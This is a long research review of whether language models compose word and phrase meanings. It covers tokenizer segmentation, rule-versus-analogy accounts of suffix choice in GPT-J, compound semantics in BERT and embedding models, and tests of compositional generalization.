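It is hard to measure how well a tokenizer's cuts match the real boundaries between word parts. A tokenizer that cuts "kitaplarımızda" into "kitap" and "larımızda" finds the boundary between the stem and the suffixes, but misses both boundaries between suffixes. According to *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025), one widely used score checks only the boundary between stem and suffixes, although tokenizers miss the boundaries between suffixes much more often. Other scores count only how many real boundaries a tokenizer finds, so they ignore cuts in the wrong places. GPT-4's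 tokenizer finds 85% of the real boundaries in Arabic news text, but only because it cuts almost everywhere, and just 23% of its cuts are at real boundaries.

### How well models tolerate unusual splits

Tokenizers may matter less for large models partly because these models can often handle text split into tokens in ways they have never received before. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) studies how this ability develops by replacing a prompt's normal tokens with others that spell the same text, such as "prob" and "able" for "probable". Unlike a paraphrase or a typing error, this changes only how the prompt is split.

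They followed OLMo 2, a seven-billion-parameter model, through its training. At each stage they compared the hidden state at the end of a normally tokenized prompt with those for other splits of the same prompt. The average difference shrank during training in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. The model had therefore learned to treat the splits as more alike, although nobody had trained it to. But the effect of typos shrank in the same way, so this may reflect a general tolerance for messy input rather than specific knowledge of how tokens are spelled.

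The model also solved more programming problems with both normal and unusual splits of the prompt, and the gain was especially large when developers trained it on example answers. The remaining differences between splits were occasionally useful. The model solved some problems it had failed with the normal split when researchers tried several others.

Models vary a great deal in how well they tolerate single-letter prompts. On school science questions, these prompts hurt Llama 3.2 far more than Gemma 2 or Qwen2.5, and Yang and colleagues found much the same pattern on their three other sets of questions. The Llama model was also the smallest of the three, so size may be part of the reason.

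These experiments used ordinary questions and programming problems, made up mostly of familiar words. When a tokenizer splits "probable" into "prob" and "able", a model's early layers can recognize the whole word and retrieve what the model has stored about it, which doesn't require knowing what "-able" means. When the tokenizer cuts through the stem of a new word, the model has no stored word to retrieve. Hofmann and colleagues found the largest benefit from better cuts in these cases, so a large model's success with familiar text doesn't show that the benefit has disappeared.

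## Do models extend word patterns by rule or by analogy?

A language model that forms a new word correctly could be applying a general rule or working by analogy with similar words. Researchers debated these two possibilities long before large language models existed, mostly in work on the English past tense.

### The past-tense debate

English speakers add "-ed" to most verbs but say "went" and "spoke". Many children say "spoke" at first, then "speaked", then "spoke" again. The traditional explanation for "speaked" is that children have discovered a rule and apply it too widely.

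Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) described a network that reproduced parts of this sequence without any explicit rule. Its input units represented short runs of sound features in the stem, and its output units represented similar runs in the past tense. The input units were connected directly to the output units. Training changed the strengths of these connections, and the same connections produced both "walked" and "went".

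In a long 1988 critique, Pinker and Prince objected, among other things, that the network received only a verb's sound, so it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. They wanted to know which theory was true of people, and later stressed that they had never claimed networks were unable in principle to learn the rule. On their dual-mechanism view, a rule produces regular forms, while irregular forms are stored in memory and their patterns can spread to similar-sounding verbs. People often accept "splang" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling", for example, presumably because of "sang" and "rang".

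As McClelland and Patterson explain, the rule account predicted that the past-tense rule would apply to every verb stem in the same way, regardless of its meaning, sound or frequency. The network account predicted that all three could affect the past-tense form.

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, showed that newer networks avoid most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. But better performance doesn't settle how people form past tenses. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back on the debate after 25 years, thought it unclear which side had won.

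### Why regular patterns can't settle it

When all the words similar to a new word follow the same pattern, rules and analogy predict the same form, as with "wugs", the plural of Berko's made-up word "wug". A high score on a regular pattern therefore doesn't favor either explanation.

Alakeel and colleagues found that GPT-4 did well on both real and invented Arabic roots, and they suggest that it applies rules. But it could have gotten the same scores, even on the invented roots, by copying the pattern from similar words. A better test needs a pattern for which similar words take different forms.

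### "-ity" or "-ness"

English has two common suffixes for turning adjectives into nouns, "-ity" and "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" ("availability"), and adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"). Some adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" take "-ity" and others take "-ness", as in "sensitivity" and "effectiveness".

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used this variation to study GPT-J in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*. Because GPT-J's training text is public, they could fit two much simpler models to the adjectives and nouns in it and test which better predicted GPT-J's choices for new words.

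The rule-based model compares pairs such as "available" and "availability", looks for sounds they share, and merges what it finds into broader and broader rules. It scores each rule's reliability by how many of the words the rule fits actually follow it, and lowers the score if there are few such words. For a new adjective, the model applies the most reliable rule that fits.

The exemplar-based model has no rules. It stores all the pairs and adds up the support for each suffix:

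support for "-ness" = the sum, over stored adjectives that take "-ness", of similarity to the new adjective × weight

Each distinct noun can have a weight of 1 or a weight equal to the number of times it occurs in the training text. Linguists call these type frequency and token frequency, respectively, but "occurrences" is clearer here because "token" already means a piece of text.

The choice of weight can change which suffix wins. In an invented example, a new adjective resembles one stored adjective that takes "-ness", with a similarity of 0.6, and three that take "-ity", each with a similarity of 0.3. If every word counts once, "-ity" wins by 0.9 to 0.6. But if each similarity is multiplied by how often the noun occurs, and the "-ness" noun occurs 1,500 times and each "-ity" noun 100 times, "-ness" wins by 900 to 90. Hofmann and colleagues fitted the rule-based model both ways, too.

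They then generated 50 invented adjectives for each class, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". Neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in GPT-J's training text. For each adjective they compared the probabilities GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns, using 12 different prompts. This table shows how often each simple model made the same choice as GPT-J:

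| Adjectives in | Nouns in training text ("-ity", "-ness") | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Exemplars, distinct words | Exemplars, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-able" | 11,081 and 1,034 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| "-ish" | 0 and 1,502 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| "-ive" | 4,508 and 2,438 | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| "-ous" | 1,372 and 2,450 | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

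In the two regular classes, all four versions made identical predictions, so they matched GPT-J equally well. In the variable classes, the exemplar model that counts occurrences matched GPT-J most closely.

The invented adjective "pepulative" shows why. Both rule-based versions predict "-ity", because their most reliable matching rule adds "-ity" after "-tive". The exemplar model also predicts "-ity" if it counts distinct words, because 88 nouns formed from "-lative" adjectives end in "-ity" and only 27 end in "-ness". But one of the closest neighbours of "pepulative" is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". Counting occurrences therefore leads the exemplar model to favour "pepulativeness", as GPT-J does.

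Hofmann and colleagues conclude that rules can't be producing all of GPT-J's nouns, but the margins are modest. For "-ous", the best model missed 30% of GPT-J's choices. For "-ive", its lead over the rule-based model that counts occurrences was 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The exemplar model that counts distinct words did worse than both rule-based models in both variable classes, so the evidence favours analogy only when the exemplar model counts occurrences.

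### Does a rule produce the regular words?

GPT-J could still use a rule for the regular classes and analogy for the rest, as the dual-mechanism view would suggest. Hofmann and colleagues tested this using real words.

GPT-J retains a lot about individual nouns. Across 48,995 adjectives in ten classes, it preferred the noun that was more common in its training text 89.5% of the time. The rate was 84% even for adjectives ending in "-ive", where the suffix alone is a poor guide.

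The researchers then selected adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the training text, and measured GPT-J's confidence in that noun:

confidence = log P(noun that occurs) − log P(noun that doesn't)

On the strict dual-mechanism view, the mind doesn't store what a rule can produce, so the frequency of a regular noun should make no difference. But in all ten classes and with all the prompts, GPT-J was more confident about nouns with over 100 occurrences than about nouns with ten or fewer.

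Frequency mattered least in the most regular classes. Hofmann and colleagues measured how divided each class was by its entropy, which is 0 if every adjective takes the same suffix and 1 bit if they are split evenly between two. Entropy accounted for 75% of the variation in the frequency effect. This pattern would be expected if the model works by analogy. When all the similar words take "-ness", they are enough for a confident answer, but when they are split between suffixes, the answer depends more on how well the model has memorized the particular noun.

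GPT-J could still handle some of the ten classes by rule, although Hofmann and colleagues infer that it handles none of them that way. Training rewards a language model for giving high probabilities to words that occur often, so we would expect a frequency effect for familiar nouns whatever the model does with new ones. GPT-J could have a general rule for adjectives in "-ish" and also store "selfishness". The result does count against the version of the dual-mechanism view in which regular words leave no trace in memory.

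Partial pooling, a statistical idea, suggests another way to combine rules and analogy. An estimate for one case starts near the average for similar cases and relies more on the case's own data as they accumulate. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, found that transformers do something like this when they estimate a word's probability in context. A model that worked this way on nouns would show frequency effects without comparing each new word with stored examples.

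### People count words, GPT-J counts occurrences

Earlier research suggests that people extend a pattern according to how many different words follow it, and largely ignore how often each one occurs. Hofmann and colleagues therefore asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the same invented adjectives. They also put the question to GPT-4. This table shows how often each model agreed with the majority of people:

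| Model | "-ive" | "-ous" |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars, distinct words | 76% | 64% |
| Rules, distinct words | 72% | 56% |
| Exemplars, occurrences | 70% | 52% |
| Rules, occurrences | 68% | 52% |
| GPT-J | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 40% |

The simple models, both rule-based and analogical, matched people better when they counted each distinct word once instead of counting every occurrence. Both language models matched people less well than any of the simple models did. Hofmann and colleagues think this is because language models can't disregard how often individual words occur. GPT-J treats "manipulativeness" as 1,544 examples of "-ness", while a person may count it as one.

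However, there were only 50 adjectives per class, so the exemplar model's lead over the rules for "-ive" amounts to two words. The majority is also a weak standard. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) report in the study's preprint that people hardly agreed with one another about the variable classes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.10 for "-ive" and 0.05 for "-ous". The preprint also reports that none of the four simple models matched GPT-4's choices for "-ive" more than half the time, so counting occurrences doesn't explain those choices.

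A second comparison used 2,835 rare English words. People rated words with recognizable parts, such as "precancellation", as more familiar than words without them, but GPT-J gave the words with recognizable parts slightly lower probabilities. This suggests that recognizable parts don't make GPT-J treat a rare word as more familiar, as they do for people. However, the two measures aren't equivalent because probabilities, unlike familiarity ratings, are supposed to reflect how often a word occurs.

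### Irregular verbs in Spanish

Learners can generalize from which forms of a verb share a stem, as well as from similarity to known words. In the Spanish verb "poner" (to put), the irregular stem "pong-" appears in "pongo" (I put) and in all six present subjunctive forms, such as "ponga". The other present-tense forms have "pon-". Neither sound nor meaning seems to explain why the "I" form belongs with the subjunctive, so learners have to learn the grouping from the verbs themselves.

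*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* compares five small transformers that learned this pattern from a few hundred verbs. In three of them, the input did not depend on the order of the grammatical labels (such as "first person" and "singular"). These three learned the grouping best, even when only 10% of the training verbs followed it, which is close to the real proportion in Spanish.

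The invented verbs showed a different pattern. People used the changed stem more often in the "I" form (37%) than in the subjunctive forms (27–29%). The three best networks did the reverse, using it in 79–88% of subjunctive forms and 0–4% of "I" forms. They seem to have learned something like "use the changed stem in the subjunctive". This generalizes over a grammatical category and looks more like a rule than like copying from similar verbs, but it isn't the Spanish pattern.

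When 90% of the training verbs were irregular, accuracy on new regular verbs fell to 24–29% in all five networks. This looks much less like a rule, because a default rule should apply to any verb that isn't an exception, however many exceptions there are. But training on mostly irregular verbs gives a learner little evidence that the regular pattern is the default.

The invented verbs also had stem changes that don't exist in Spanish, such as "bus-" and "but-". The networks may have failed because the sounds were unfamiliar, not because they had missed the grouping.

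### Do general patterns come first in training?

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that GPT-2 learned general patterns before it learned about individual words. A model that relied mainly on stored examples might be expected to do the reverse. They tracked GPT-2's predictions after verbs of giving ("give", "sell") and verbs of motion ("go", "walk") during training. Its predictions for the two classes began to differ about 50 training steps before its predictions for verbs within each class did. For two other classes, both changes happened at the same time. A simple program that counted the words following each verb learned about individual verbs first. Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction.

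Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that a learner with no abstractions can produce the same order. Their learner memorizes what follows each verb and shares nothing between verbs:

P(word after verb) = (count of the word after the verb + k) ÷ (occurrences of the verb + k × vocabulary size)

The larger the number k, the less the learner changes its estimates after each example. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the first word to follow a verb becomes about 90 times as probable as before if k = 0.01, but only twice as probable if k = 1. In simulations with k at 0.1 or less, individual verbs diverged first in about 98–99% of runs. With k = 1, the classes separated first in 70% of runs, because chance patterns in a few early examples had little effect on the learner's estimates.

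The order of learning is therefore poor evidence for abstraction. Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the distinction between knowledge of single words and knowledge of patterns across words is clear in networks. Learning which words follow "give" includes learning what "give" shares with "sell". The same connections can store both kinds of knowledge, as they did in the 1986 past-tense network.

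### How far the "-ness" result extends

GPT-J dates from 2021 and has only six billion parameters. The comparison with GPT-4 is less informative because that model's training text isn't public, and neither result shows how the models of late 2026 behave. The study also covers only the choice between "-ity" and "-ness", on which English speakers disagree. A model could make that choice by analogy and still form plurals by rule.

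The study also tested only one kind of rule-based model, which always applies its single most reliable rule. Rules that combined several sources of evidence might match GPT-J better. The exemplar model compares only how words sound. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* cites earlier work in which language models generalized best when they represented a new word as similar to words with related meanings. An invented adjective like "pepulative" has no meaning, so the test leaves out similarity of meaning, which may strongly affect how language models generalize.

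All of this evidence comes from language models' outputs. Looking inside the models could show whether regular and irregular words involve different components. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) reports that several attention heads matter for both regular and irregular verbs, which is consistent with a shared mechanism. But that study is about subject-verb agreement, and the shared heads could still feed into separate processes in later layers.

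### Is analogy incompatible with composition?

Extending word patterns by analogy is incompatible with composition if composition requires each part to make the same contribution to every word, whatever the word resembles. A purely analogical system stores thousands of whole nouns, such as "manipulativeness" and "selfishness", with no separate entry for "-ness". It treats a new noun according to which stored nouns are closest, so its success with new nouns should be uneven. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a theory of systematic thought had to exclude such unevenness.

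Analogy and rules are arguably compatible. To get from "manipulative" and "manipulativeness" to "pepulativeness", a system has to find the difference between the two known words and apply it to "pepulative", which in effect separates "-ness" from its stem. If it does the same with meaning, it arrives at "the quality of being pepulative", as a rule would. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) goes further and argues that the ability to represent and manipulate relationships, which it equates with analogy, is the key to genuine linguistic generalization.

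The "-ness" study doesn't show which of these views is right, because it concerns the form of words, not their meaning. "Pepulativity" and "pepulativeness" would mean much the same thing. English speakers may hesitate over which to use and still understand both, so a model could also choose the suffix by analogy and work out the meaning from the parts.

A test of meaning would define invented adjectives in the prompt and ask the model about nouns formed from them. Some of the adjectives would closely resemble familiar ones that take "-ness", in both sound and meaning, and others would resemble none. If the model understood all the nouns equally well, that would be good evidence for a general rule. If its understanding declined steadily as the adjectives became less like familiar ones, analogy would be the better explanation, and the model would be able to compose meanings only for words similar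 to its examples.

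## What do compounds and phrases add to the evidence?

A model that composes meanings also has to recognize when the parts would give the wrong meaning. Compounds are a good test of this because their form doesn't show whether to take them literally. "Music festival" and "ivory tower" are both pairs of nouns, but a music festival is a festival of music, while a professor in an ivory tower is out of touch with ordinary life.

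Both parts of a compound are also words, so researchers can compare the compound's vector directly with the vectors of its parts, without first estimating a vector for an affix like "-ness".

### Do BERT's vectors match people's ratings?

*Probing BERT for German Compound Semantics* (Miletić, Schmid and Schulte im Walde, 2025) tested a German version of BERT on 868 compounds. Experts had rated how much each part contributes to the compound's meaning, on a scale from 1 (opaque) to 6 (transparent).

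| Compound | Parts | Meaning | Rating of first part | Rating of second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erbsensuppe | pea, soup | pea soup | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Kirchspiel | church, game | parish | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Eifersucht | zeal, addiction | jealousy | 2.0 | 2.1 |

BERT's tokenizer could have split these compounds in the wrong place, so the researchers took 100 sentences for each compound and replaced it with its two parts as separate words. They recorded vectors for each part, the average of the two parts and the rest of the sentence, then measured the cosines between these vectors. If BERT represents transparency, some of these cosines should be higher for "Erbsensuppe" than for "Eifersucht".

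The best rank correlations with the ratings were 0.33 for first parts and 0.43 for second parts. These are probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked them from nearly 3,500 combinations of layers, vectors and model versions. Vectors built from word counts had done better on the same compounds (0.49 and 0.59). An English BERT had also done better with the same method (0.55 and 0.65). Miletić and colleagues suggest that German is harder because its speakers form compounds more freely, which makes the parts more ambiguous. Splitting the compounds may also have made the task harder, by giving the German model text unlike its training data.

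Comparing a part with the rest of the sentence worked best. This makes sense, since sentences about pea soup are also about soup, while sentences about jealousy are rarely about addiction. But the score may then reflect only whether a part fits the topic, which doesn't require the model to combine anything.

Averaged over all the comparisons, the first layer after the embeddings did best, and the last layer had no correlation with the ratings of first parts. Earlier results for English differ on which layers are best. In 2023, Miletić and Schulte im Walde got their best results from BERT's early layers, using compounds written with a space, while Buijtelaar and Pezzelle got theirs from later layers, using compounds written as one word. A model may need more layers for a joined word because it has to put the word back together before it can represent the meaning. The German result fits this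 explanation, because the early layers did best on compounds that the researchers had split.

How researchers score the vectors can also change the conclusion. *The 'aftermath' of compounds* (Joshi, 2025) compared BERT with GloVe, an older model with one vector per word, on 628 English compounds. Joshi concludes that BERT matches people better, partly because its transparency scores fall closer to the range of the human ratings. But GloVe's scores correlated better with people's ratings of how predictable each compound's meaning is (0.31, against 0.10 for BERT). BERT's vectors tend to have high cosines with one another whatever the words mean, which could bring its scores close to the human range without making them informative.

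### Adding up the parts of a compound

*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) runs a broader test on newer models. It uses BERT and three commercial embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector for uses such as search. For 8,956 compounds from the LADEC database, the study tried to predict each compound's vector from the vectors of its two parts, using six composition functions. Linear regression did best, but simple addition, which has no parameters to fit, came close.

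| Model | Cosine, regression | Cosine, addition | Separation from unrelated pairs, addition | Correlation with human ratings, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| OpenAI | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.29 | −0.11 |

The separation column compares the cosines in the addition column with cosines between unrelated compounds, such as "bookstore" and "seashell". It is 0 if the two sets of cosines have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. BERT has the highest cosines and by far the worst separation, because unrelated compounds also have similar vectors in BERT. OpenAI's cosines are much lower, but its separation is as good as Google's.

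The last column shows the correlation between how well addition fits a compound and people's ratings of whether the parts predict the meaning. This correlation is positive but modest for the three newer models, so addition fits transparent compounds somewhat better than opaque ones, but its fit depends mostly on other things.

Nagar and colleagues also joined parts of real compounds to make 10,000 new ones, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut". Addition predicted the new compounds' vectors about as well as those of existing compounds (0.86 against 0.85 for Mistral). They infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training data. This doesn't follow, because they tested only trained models. An untrained network with the same architecture would have been the natural comparison.

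The result for new compounds could also arise without composition. A model that has never received "zoodough" has little to base its vector on except "zoo" and "dough", so that vector may stay close to theirs without representing a dough for zoos. If the fit measured composed meaning, we would expect it to be clearly worse for real compounds, because some of them, like "dumbbell", are opaque.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that both parts contribute. It used 300 phrases that pair a colour with an object, such as "red ball". In the newer models, the vector for such a phrase was closer to the sum of its two words' vectors than to either word's vector alone. It was closer still to the vector for a paraphrase such as "red-colored ball".

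### The "-bill" in "hornbill"

All these comparisons assume that a part means the same thing inside the compound as it does alone, but often it doesn't. "Bill" usually means a proposed law or a demand for payment, but in "hornbill", "shoebill" and "spoonbill" it means a beak. The German word "Kette" ("chain") refers to a row of mountains in "Bergkette", a group of businesses in "Hotelkette" and a piece of jewellery in "Halskette".

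In *CAOSS and transcendence*, Günther and Marelli (2021) found a way to measure such shifts. They fitted full addition, with one matrix for first parts and one for second parts, to word2vec vectors for 4,429 English compounds. Multiplying a word's vector by one of these matrices gives a vector for the word in that role, so "bill" has one vector as a free word and another as the second part of a compound.

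The five words nearest to the free word "bill" were "bills", "legislation", "amendment", "act" and "reauthorization". The nearest neighbours of "-bill" were "-bird", "-tail", "-lark", "-catcher" (as in "flycatcher") and "-cap" (as in "blackcap"), which all occur in names of birds. The function has no separate entry for "-bill" and applies the same matrix to every second part. The vector for "bill" probably contains a little information about its use for beaks, which the matrix strengthens.

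Other words hardly change in compounds. A "granddaughter" and a "goddaughter" are both daughters of a sort, and the vector for "-daughter" stays close to the one for "daughter". Across about 1,100 first parts and 900 second parts, the similarity between a word's free vector and its vector in a compound correlated with people's ratings of how much meaning the word keeps (0.31 and 0.32, respectively). First parts shifted more on average, which makes sense because the second part usually names the kind of thing the compound refers to.

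Transparency scores can therefore miss composition. "Hornbill" seems opaque compared with the ordinary meaning of "bill", but it follows a regular pattern that also covers "shoebill" and "spoonbill". Someone who knew the pattern could guess that an unfamiliar "-bill" was a bird. A transformer could make the same shift in meaning by using attention to add information from "horn" to the vector at "bill", but Günther and Marelli did not test a transformer.

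### Predicting a phrase from its halves

In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig extended the question to phrases of any length. They used BERT, two related models and GPT-2, all of which are now old. Their 823,000 phrases came from text that linguists had annotated with its grammatical structure, so each phrase could be divided in two at a grammatical boundary. The best simple rule was a weighted sum of the two halves plus a constant. For one kind of BERT vector it was:

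"green eggs and ham" ≈ 12 × "green eggs" + 20 × "and ham" + constant

The second half generally contributed more. The raw cosines were very high, partly because these models' vectors all point in similar directions, but the rule still predicted the right phrase better than a random one.

Liu and Neubig then tested whether the rule fitted idioms less well than ordinary phrases, as it should. They matched each idiom with ordinary phrases that had the same grammar and a similar frequency. For example, they matched "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". Three people rated how compositional 1,001 of these phrases were. Of eight correlations between the ratings and how well the rule fitted, the highest was 0.19 and five were below 0.05. When they compared idioms with their matched phrases, the rule fitted the idiom worse only 60% of the time in the best model, compared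 with 50% by chance.

The models' vectors also often didn't match people's judgments of which word contributes more to a phrase's meaning. People said that "gas" contributes more to "noble gas" than "noble" does, but RoBERTa's vector for the phrase was closer to its vector for "noble".

As with compounds, the parts predict the vector fairly well even when they don't predict the meaning. This isn't necessarily a mistake by the model, which needs to keep track of which words a text contains as well as what they mean. Its vector for "ivory tower" may therefore retain "ivory" and "tower" alongside the idiomatic sense. If so, a good fit shows that the words are still present in the vector, and the idiom's meaning could be in the part that the rule fails to predict.

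### Trenchcoats and turncoats

Researchers can also test whether a model understands a combination by asking it what follows from the combination. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares models' answers with their hidden states on three tests.

| Test | The inference holds | The inference fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping an adjective | "set a new record" to "set a record" | "the alleged thief" to "the thief" |
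| Moving to a broader category | "red car" to "red vehicle" | "small elephant" to "small animal" |
| Identifying the kind of thing | "trenchcoat" to "coat" | "turncoat" to "coat" |

The second test is the most demanding, because an elephant can be small for an elephant without being a small animal. The third directly tests whether the model can tell when not to combine the meanings of a word's parts, since a turncoat is a traitor, not a kind of coat. It has 45 items, and the model had to choose which of two words was closer in meaning to "coat".

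The twelve models came from four families that are no longer current. The accuracy of their answers followed no clear pattern. On the third test, a larger version of Llama 2 got 46% right and a smaller one 67%. Training CodeLlama to follow instructions reduced its score from 96% to 71%. Results from the hidden states were much more consistent, with linear probes on the first two tests and cosines on the third doing better than chance in every model. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably represent compositional information but don't always use it in their answers.

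Both halves of this conclusion need caution because some models may not have judged the examples. Five of the twelve scored exactly 33.33 on the second test, which is what a model would score by always giving the same answer if both answers were equally common. Three scored exactly 78.49 on the first test, which also suggests that they always gave the same answer. The way the researchers posed the questions could have caused these failures.

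The probes could have used shortcuts. A probe can learn, without any information about the noun, that "alleged" usually blocks the inference. A model that has stored "trenchcoat" and "turncoat" as whole words can distinguish them, so success on the third test doesn't show that it composed the first and treated the second as an exception. The researchers note that they didn't test whether the models use what the probes found.

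### Roles and fillers in sentences

Stronger evidence for structure inside models comes from sentences. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks represent information as Smolensky's tensor products, which combine a vector for each part with a vector for its role. The method has three steps:

1. Assign a role to every word in the input, such as "subject" or "adjective describing the object".
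2. Train vectors for the words and the roles until their tensor products, added together and passed through a linear transformation, closely match the network's own vectors.
3. Put these approximations into the network in place of its own vectors, and check whether it still gives the right answer.

They applied this to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar, including turning active sentences into passive ones. Replacing the model's vectors for the variable part of the input with approximations in every layer lowered its average accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. Approximations that recorded which words were present but not their roles did worse.

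They also edited a single role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended new answer 90% of the time. This shows that the model uses the structure, which a high cosine similarity could not show.

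The model could still have had a separate vector for each pairing, such as "scientist as subject", with nothing in common between pairings. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some pairings out when they trained the approximations, then tested the approximations on sentences that contained those pairings. On every task except arithmetic, the approximations of GPT-OSS still worked much better than they would have if the model had no shared roles, so the roles seem to be general.

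This doesn't show that GPT-OSS could handle a combination it hadn't seen, because it had presumably met many of the pairings in training. The researchers withheld them only from their approximations. McCoy and colleagues illustrate the difference with word2vec, a lookup table. Even if its vector for "queen" equalled "king" minus "man" plus "woman", removing "queen" from the training text would leave it without a sensible vector for the word. A network can therefore have compositional representations of familiar combinations and still fail on new ones.

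The study also left out the main difficulties with words. The researchers used only words that GPT-OSS encodes as a single token, and their tasks depend on the positions of words rather than on unpredictable meanings. A model does not need the idiomatic meaning of "ivory tower" to put "The ivory tower impressed the visitor" into the passive.

### Parts right, whole wrong

A second line of work concerns new combinations directly. Lake and Baroni trained small networks on a long series of artificial languages to teach them to work out the rules of a new language from a few examples. The networks did very well, and many people took this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, repeated the training and examined what the networks had learned.

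In these languages, some invented words stand for colours and others for operations, such as repeating or reordering the colours around them. The network receives 14 examples and has to translate new sequences. The transformer got 95.2% of them right. But 178 of the 200 test languages used a combination of rule types that had also appeared in training, so the test mostly required putting new words into familiar patterns.

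The most informative experiment used two operations, one that reverses its inputs (f) and one that keeps their order (g). The examples showed both operations and how they combine in pairs, and the transformer reproduced every example correctly. The researchers then tested it on chains of three operations, and on the inner and outer steps of each chain separately.

| Chain | Both steps correct when asked separately | Whole chain correct |
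|---|---|---|
| f, g, f | 98.8% | 0% |
| g, f, g | 100% | 2.6% |

The transformer answered f, f, f perfectly, so length didn't cause its errors on f, g, f. In most of those errors, it gave the answer for f, f, f.

Changes to the form of a rule had a similar effect. The transformer scored 95% on new pairings of familiar rule components, but both networks scored only 13–45% on several kinds of rule that changed one property, such as the position of the operation word. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the networks recombine patterns they have practised instead of learning the rules, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge therefore remains open.

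That conclusion is well supported for these networks, but they are small and trained only on artificial languages. Willkomm and colleagues suggest that large language models may have a similar problem, hidden by the variety of their training text, but they did not test any. It is also unknown how people would do on the same chains.

The two studies from 2026 are compatible because they address different questions. McCoy and colleagues examined tasks that GPT-OSS mostly does well and found separable parts in its vectors. Willkomm and colleagues examined what networks do when familiar rules must be combined in a new way. Finding parts in a vector therefore should not count as proof that a network can apply any rule to them.

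### From words to sentences

Words are in some ways an easier case than sentences because they are short, and the common ones occur so often that a model can memorize them. McCoy and colleagues could form about 100,000 sentences like "The spy helped the poet" from 80 nouns and 16 verbs. Eighty adjectives and ten suffixes give at most 800 words with one suffix each, and English uses only some of these, so a model could easily store them all. Correct use of "kindness" is therefore very weak evidence that a model can compose sentences, most of which are new to it.

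In other ways, words are harder than sentences. Their meanings are less regular, as in "recycle" and "turncoat". Compounds also leave out how their parts are related, which a sentence would usually make clear with a verb or preposition. Nothing in "pea soup" or "mailman" indicates that the soup contains peas but the man delivers mail. Tokenizers also split many words at arbitrary points, while the common words in a sentence are mostly kept whole. A model that can't interpret "show" plus "n" might still understand "The spy was shown the map" when "shown" is a single token. So failures on words are also weak evidence about how a model handles sentences.

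The comparison would be fairer if a word and a phrase expressed the same new meaning. Researchers could again teach a model that "flim" means to fold, then ask about a "reflimmable" letter, an "unflimmable" one, an "unreflimmable" one and "a letter that nobody can flim again". The last two mean the same, and the model can't have memorized either. If it understood the phrase but not "unreflimmable", the likely cause would be the word's form or how the tokenizer split it, since the model would have shown that it could combine the meanings. If it understood "reflimmable" and "unflimmable" but neither "unreflimmable" nor the phrase, it would have the same problem as the small transformer, which got each step right but made mistakes when it had to chain them.
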